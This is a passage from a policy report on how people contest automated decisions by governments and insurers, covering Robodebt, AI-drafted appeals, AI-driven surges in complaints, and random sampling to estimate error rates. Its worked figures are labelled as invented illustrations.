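Collective claims can also change what an agency gains from its errors. The two settlements will cost the government up to A$660 million, on top of the roughly A$751 million that it recovered and had to refund. That is up to A$1.88 paid out for every dollar it took. Ignoring running costs and politics, a government that cared only about money would still expect to gain from such a scheme if it thought the chance of having to pay was below about 53%.

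### Who brings these challenges, and how organisations resist them

Pi and her colleagues found that people and organisations contest AI systems for different reasons. Affected individuals usually act after a tangible personal loss. Public-interest groups step in when the harm is spread too thinly for one person to prove, and may coordinate similar cases, file class actions or run campaigns. Unions and employees sometimes object before any harm occurs. Regulators also bring challenges, but gaps in the law can limit what they achieve. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, for instance, has largely avoided paying fines in the EU by arguing that it falls outside European jurisdiction. The 43 disputes in the study came from news reports, academic studies and a database of AI incidents, so complaints that an organisation quietly settled or ignored are missing.

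Organisations have several ways to stop a collective challenge before anyone examines the system. Arkansas, for example, argued that its Medicaid patients had to complete the individual appeals process before they could go to court. The state's supreme court rejected this argument, but there is still reason for caution about appeals in general. A legislature could require people to appeal individually before going to court, which would delay any challenge to the whole system.

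Companies may also deny that they made the decision. Job seekers who allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them applied to many different employers, so a complaint to one employer would do little about the software itself. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. The court rejected that argument, but the case is still unresolved. The insurer UnitedHealth, which faces a class action, has stressed that its tool only advises the people who decide, and it has tried to limit what the plaintiffs can learn about the algorithm.

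Some disputes also last much longer than others. The UK government withdrew the A-level grading algorithm in the same year it was used, because the harm was obvious, the responsibility was clear and an alternative was easy to adopt. In the Idaho case about care budgets, the state first resisted scrutiny by claiming its formula was a trade secret, and the dispute was still unresolved after fourteen years.

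### Correcting like cases without a lawsuit

A law could oblige an agency that loses one case to find and correct every other case with the same fault. One successful appeal would then be enough, even if hardly anybody appealed. If n people suffer the same error, and each of them independently has a chance a × r of appealing and winning, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − a × r)^n

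Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached external review. The table uses that 0.05% take-up and an 80% success rate.

| People affected by the same error | Chance that at least one of them wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

A duty to correct similar cases would therefore work best for the errors that do the most damage. But the reviewer has to identify the flaw. If he restores Anna's allowance because her payslips convince him, and never asks why the program got her case wrong, the agency won't know which other cases to check.

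Finding those files can also be difficult. The Australian department had not labelled its Robodebts, so staff had to count the ones that had reached the tribunal by reading the debt files and looking for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. To make such files easier to find, agencies would need to record the data and program version used for each decision.

An agency should be able to appeal a ruling before the duty applies, because otherwise one reviewer's mistake could spread to thousands of files. The duty should also cover cases in which the agency concedes before a ruling, as the department did when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero. Since a corrected rule may be worse for some people, the agency should reopen old decisions only in people's favour.

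When the president of Australia's new tribunal refers a systemic issue to an agency, the agency has three months to report what it has done, but Carney points out that nothing guarantees it will actually fix the problem. In 2024 a panel of the old tribunal ruled that a person's earnings had apparently been assigned to the wrong benefit fortnights, and the department suspended recovery of the affected overpayments in response. The new tribunal referred the matter for a wider inquiry, but the responsible council declined to hold one. In the UK, after similar findings about how Universal Credit treats irregular earnings, the government refused to change the general scheme because rebuilding it would cost too much.

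Some systemic errors never come up on appeal. From April 2022, Australian rules for automatically cancelling jobseekers' payments did not match the legislation, and the tribunal neither detected the problem nor referred it. The department eventually noticed and paused the cancellations itself. Carney therefore considers the new referral powers necessary but "quite insufficient". He argues for full transparency about the algorithms that governments use, and discusses new regulators and forms of oversight that don't wait for somebody to appeal.

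## Ways to make contesting a decision cheap

In the invented examples so far, nine in ten people with a wrong decision never object, so most errors stand however good the reviewers are. An agency can get more people to appeal by doing some of the work that an appeal usually leaves to them. Software that drafts appeals now does some of this work too, whether or not the person has a good case.

### A text field that stops the computer

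Section 155(4) of the German Fiscal Code, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, lets tax offices assess a return without any official reading it, as long as nothing in the case gives an official a reason to handle it. Taxpayers can supply such a reason themselves, because section 150(7) gives them a place on the return to raise points they think need a person's attention. *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?* ("Is the free-text field a tax trap?"), by Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys, discusses this provision and traces the system to a law of 2016.

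Taxpayers fill in the field before the decision, so nobody loses money while waiting for a review. This would have helped Ben, the kitchen hand in the Robodebt example. If the department's website had included a text field beside his annual income, he could have typed that he only worked from July to December, and an official would have had to look at the dates.

The time officials spend depends on how many people write something in the field. Kube (2021) reports in *Steuer 4.0* that German officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return. If 3% of 100,000 people used the field and each case took 20 minutes, officials would need 1,000 hours. It is unclear how many German taxpayers use the field or how often it changes their tax. The field's main weakness is that people have to guess what the program will get wrong. Anna, for example, had no reason to tell the agency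 about her bus ride until the letter came.

### Work that the agency can take over

After the letter arrives, Anna could start her appeal by phone. If the agency treats any expression of disagreement as an appeal, whoever answers can write down that she came home by bus and open the case. The call might take ten minutes. The closest test is HMRC's 2025 decision to let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone.

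A more generous rule would cancel the decision as soon as somebody objects in time. This goes further than a stay, because the agency would also have to prove its case before cutting the allowance again. The rule suits corrections that an agency can easily prove when it is right, such as fixing an arithmetic mistake. It suits Anna's case less well, because her neighbour Paul, who really did emigrate, could keep his allowance for months by sending a one-sentence objection.

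The agency can also gather the evidence itself. The share of PIP reconsiderations that changed an award rose sharply after the department began contacting claimants for more evidence in 2019. A program can search payroll records at almost no cost, but calling a doctor takes an official's time and requires the claimant's consent.

People who lose a first review often stop there. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal upheld at first review goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Doing the same for PIP would send the tribunal roughly two and a half times as many cases, and its backlog is already growing.

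A deadline can put some pressure on the agency. Under a rule of reversal by default, Anna wins if nobody decides her appeal in time. Appeals Centre Europe applies a similar rule to social media platforms that do not send it the disputed content. Reversal by default gives an agency a reason to hire enough reviewers, but it also lets people with weak cases win when the agency falls behind.

Some people need an advocate. Landau and colleagues describe the capacity of free legal services in the US as severely limited, so a government that relies on appeals could pay for more advocates. If an advocate costs 40 euros an hour and spends three hours on a case, the state pays 120 euros to contest a cut of 1,000 euros. A good advocate can also tell Paul that he will lose. How the state pays them also matters. In the Netherlands, firms earned fees for objecting to property tax valuations on owners'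 behalf, and *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that a reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request. An advocate paid for each case assessed, whether or not it goes ahead, has less reason to file hopeless appeals.

### Appeals written by software

American patients can already use software to write appeals against their insurers. Counterforce Health offers this for free, and Claimable charges $50. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, Claimable restricts its software to selected medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals so that it doesn't invent sources. As a result, it covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

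Claimable puts its success rate at 75%, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. That figure is hard to interpret because insurers' reversal rates on appeal in 2024 already ranged from about a third on the federal marketplace to four-fifths in Medicare Advantage. People who pay $50 to contest the refusal of a listed treatment also probably have better cases than most.

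The text of an appeal sometimes matters little. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) describes how a patient, Reisen, sent Pennsylvania's insurance regulator an 11-page letter written by Counterforce's AI system and got her medication on the third appeal. Her insurer said that a reviewer had overlooked her ADHD diagnosis and that the AI had not influenced the decision. If that is true, one sentence pointing to the diagnosis should have been enough.

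The software may help more with procedure. In September 2026 a Californian, Donald Grant, used Claimable to contest his insurer's refusal to pay an outside surgeon at the normal rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes his letter, which cites a 72-hour deadline for urgent claims and demands the complete file and a named specialist who had no part in the original refusal. Few patients know they can ask for these things.

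Evidence from courts is less encouraging. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. He then inferred from the text of complaints which ones had been drafted with AI. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints he flagged and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law but won no more often, and they came disproportionately from people filing for the first time in his sample. He does not claim that AI caused the rise, although *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) also finds that self-representation rose most where people have to write a complaint themselves. In Social Security cases, which are closest to Anna's, the share without a lawyer fell by 2.31 percentage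 points.

People may also do worse when the other side has a lawyer. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems, users reported a good result in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% where the opponent had one. These results are self-reported, and people who win may be more likely to post.

### Are complaint bodies overloaded?

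Many complaint bodies say that AI is adding to their work. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for government services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed at least partly to AI. In most of them, people used a language model to write the text and did everything else by hand. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some submissions exceeded 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants there had become more likely to win.

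Other bodies report the same pattern:

- The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 54% more of them in 2025, partly because AI tools suggested the office to people looking for help, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). The number of inquiries rose by only 19%.
- Australia's workplace tribunal has seen its workload grow by 70% in three years, as described in The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase in three years*. It plans to make people disclose AI use and is trying to settle more disputes early.
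- Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service blames delays on complaints that cite invented laws and rulings, reports Lipson, in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*.

Much of the recent rise in appeals may have causes other than AI. Britain's administrative tribunals had a record backlog of nearly 330,000 cases in early 2026, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*. The institute attributes the steep rise in appeals over special educational needs and asylum largely to people requesting more services and officials making more decisions. Schmitz and colleagues concede that some of the surges they report began before ChatGPT, and they consider the effects so far moderate.

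### Cheap appeals for everyone

Cheaper appeals attract people with bad cases as well as good ones. If software cuts the cost of appealing from 300 euros to 50, even Paul will appeal, since his slim chance of success is worth 100 euros. The table compares the earlier example of 100,000 cuts, 10,000 of them wrong, with a hypothetical future in which 40% of wronged people and 20% of everyone else appeal. In both cases, reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see.

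| Invented figures | Appealing is laborious | Appealing is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong cuts | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against correct cuts | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Errors corrected | 800 | 3,200 |
| Share of appeals with a good case | 36% | 18% |
| Staff time at one hour per appeal | 2,800 hours | 22,000 hours |

Easy appeals now correct slightly more errors than the routine three-minute check, which found 3,000, but they take more than four times as many reviewer hours. If the agency has only the 5,000 hours that the routine check took, reviewers get less than 14 minutes per appeal and will probably miss more errors. They also have more reason to uphold every decision, since that would be right 82% of the time.

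Reversal by default would make this much worse. With 5,000 hours, the agency could decide 5,000 appeals properly, and the other 17,000 people would win because the agency missed the deadline. The original decision would have been correct for about 13,900 of them. Claimants would even gain from flooding the agency with appeals. A safer rule would continue payments after a missed deadline until an official decides the appeal.

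Governments can most easily reduce the number of appeals by making appeals harder again. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added such obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Fees are effective and quick to introduce, but they deter poorer people most, and many jurisdictions forbid them for welfare applications. Verifying identity and limiting how often each person can file would stop mass submissions, but not 18,000 people who each appeal once.

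An agency can also make weak appeals quicker to decide. A short form could ask what is wrong in the record and how the agency can check it, so that a polished letter has no advantage over a clumsy one. The law firm CMS advises in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* that organisations commonly don't have to answer every point in a long AI-written complaint and should concentrate on the core issues. If officials could decide each weak appeal in ten minutes, the 22,000 appeals would take 7,000 hours. But they might dismiss a good case just as quickly because the claimant explained it badly. Documents can also mislead, since some Brazilians have applied for disability benefits with medical certificates made by AI, so records that the agency obtains itself are safer.

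Agencies and companies are likely to respond with their own software. Governments introduced AI tools in response to a quarter of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues studied. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* describes patent filings by subsidiaries of the insurer UnitedHealth for technology that could request approval for treatment, deny the request, appeal the denial and review the appeal. The filings do not show that anyone uses it. If both sides used such software, a person with a good case would still need a human who can look at the facts.

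### A random sample of decisions

Making appeals easier also makes a high appeal rate a less reliable sign of a faulty system. In the example, the share of people who appeal rises from 2.8% to 22% even though the program's accuracy does not change.

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose a check that doesn't depend on anybody complaining, which they call prospective benchmarking. They would require agencies to reserve a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand, so that agencies, courts and the public can compare these decisions with the program's. To show the risk of letting agencies judge themselves, they cite Sunnyvale, California, which became famous in the 1990s for measuring its own performance. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it dropped the overall measure. A comparison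 based on randomly selected cases is harder for an agency to manipulate.

Suppose the agency reserves 2% of the 100,000 cuts, or 2,000 cases, and officials find that the program was wrong in 200 of them. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%. Chance alone could have put a few more or fewer errors into the sample, so the estimate has a margin of error, which for 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) ÷ n)

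where e is the error rate in the sample and n the number of cases in it. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 2,000), or 1.3 percentage points. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that between 8,700 and 11,300 of its 100,000 cuts are wrong.

| Errors found in 2,000 cases | Estimated error rate | Margin of error | Likely number of wrong cuts in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | — | at most about 150 |
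| 20 | 1% | 0.4 points | 600 to 1,400 |
| 200 | 10% | 1.3 points | 8,700 to 11,300 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2.2 points | 47,800 to 52,200 |

The agency can now estimate how many errors its appeals miss. If appeals corrected 800 of about 10,000 errors, they corrected around 8%, or between 7% and 9% allowing for the margin of error.

The number of cases sampled matters more than the percentage. A lender that refuses 1,000 loans and samples 2% checks only 20 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it would do better to check every refusal. A sample of 2,000 can also miss a rare fault. If a flaw wrongly cuts off 50 of the 100,000 people, there is roughly a one in three chance that the sample includes none of them.

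The margin of error also doesn't account for mistakes by the officials. If they spend three minutes on each of the 2,000 files and find only 60 of the 200 errors, the agency will conclude that its program is wrong 3% of the time instead of 10%. The officials therefore need time to phone people, and they should decide each case before they see the program's answer. At an hour per case, this takes 2,000 hours.

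HMRC could have avoided many wrong decisions by checking a sample before it suspended payments to nearly 24,000 families. It expected about 36% of them to be eligible. If experienced staff had first examined a random 2%, about 475 cases, they would probably have found about 61% eligible, give or take about four points. The sample would also have included about 17 families from Northern Ireland, roughly 15 of them eligible, which might have led someone to ask how people there travel home.

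### One combined procedure

An agency could combine these measures. Before it proposes a cut, its program searches every record the agency can lawfully obtain. An official then decides any case where a mistake could do lasting harm, or where the agency has reason to think the person can't be reached. Everyone else gets a letter with the reasons, and any reply counts as an appeal. Payments continue for people who object in time until an official has looked at their evidence. If the official upholds the decision, the case goes to an independent reviewer. Officials also decide a random 2% of cases by hand. Whenever an appeal or the sample reveals a shared fault, the agency reopens similar cases.

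Anna would probably never receive a letter, because the program would find her wages. If she were self-employed, she would get the letter, phone the agency and keep her allowance until somebody had seen her bus ticket. Paul could also object, and would gain a few weeks' money unless the agency reclaimed it.

| Part of the procedure | Closest real example | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Search records before the cut | HMRC's pilot and its current process | Fewer eligible families seem to lose money now, though HMRC changed other things too |
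| Official decides irreversible cases | EU rule on dismissing platform workers | Too new to judge |
| Any disagreement counts as an appeal | HMRC's confirmations by phone | More families kept their money, probably including some ineligible ones |
| Payments continue until an official decides | Medicaid, if the patient asks in time | Long in use, but not limited to automated decisions |
| Automatic second review | Medicare Advantage | In use; may make insurers more careful at the first appeal |
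| Random sample decided by hand | Random checks in German tax assessment | German law requires a sufficient random selection of cases; Engstrom and Ho's fuller comparison is a proposal |
| Reopening similar cases | Refunds after Robodebt | Happened only under pressure from the courts |

The combination seems to be untested, and it takes a lot of staff time. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 cuts could do lasting harm and an official spends an hour on each. The sample takes 2,000 hours, and appeals against the remaining cuts take about 2,700 if people appeal as rarely as in the first example. The total is about 9,700 hours, nearly twice as long as the three-minute check, not counting continued payments and second reviews. If 22% of people appealed, the total would be about 28,000 hours.

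An agency could test whether the extra work is worthwhile by using the new procedure for a random half of its cases and its current one for the rest. After the appeal deadline, officials would re-examine a sample from each half, count the remaining errors, and measure how long the people affected had gone without money.
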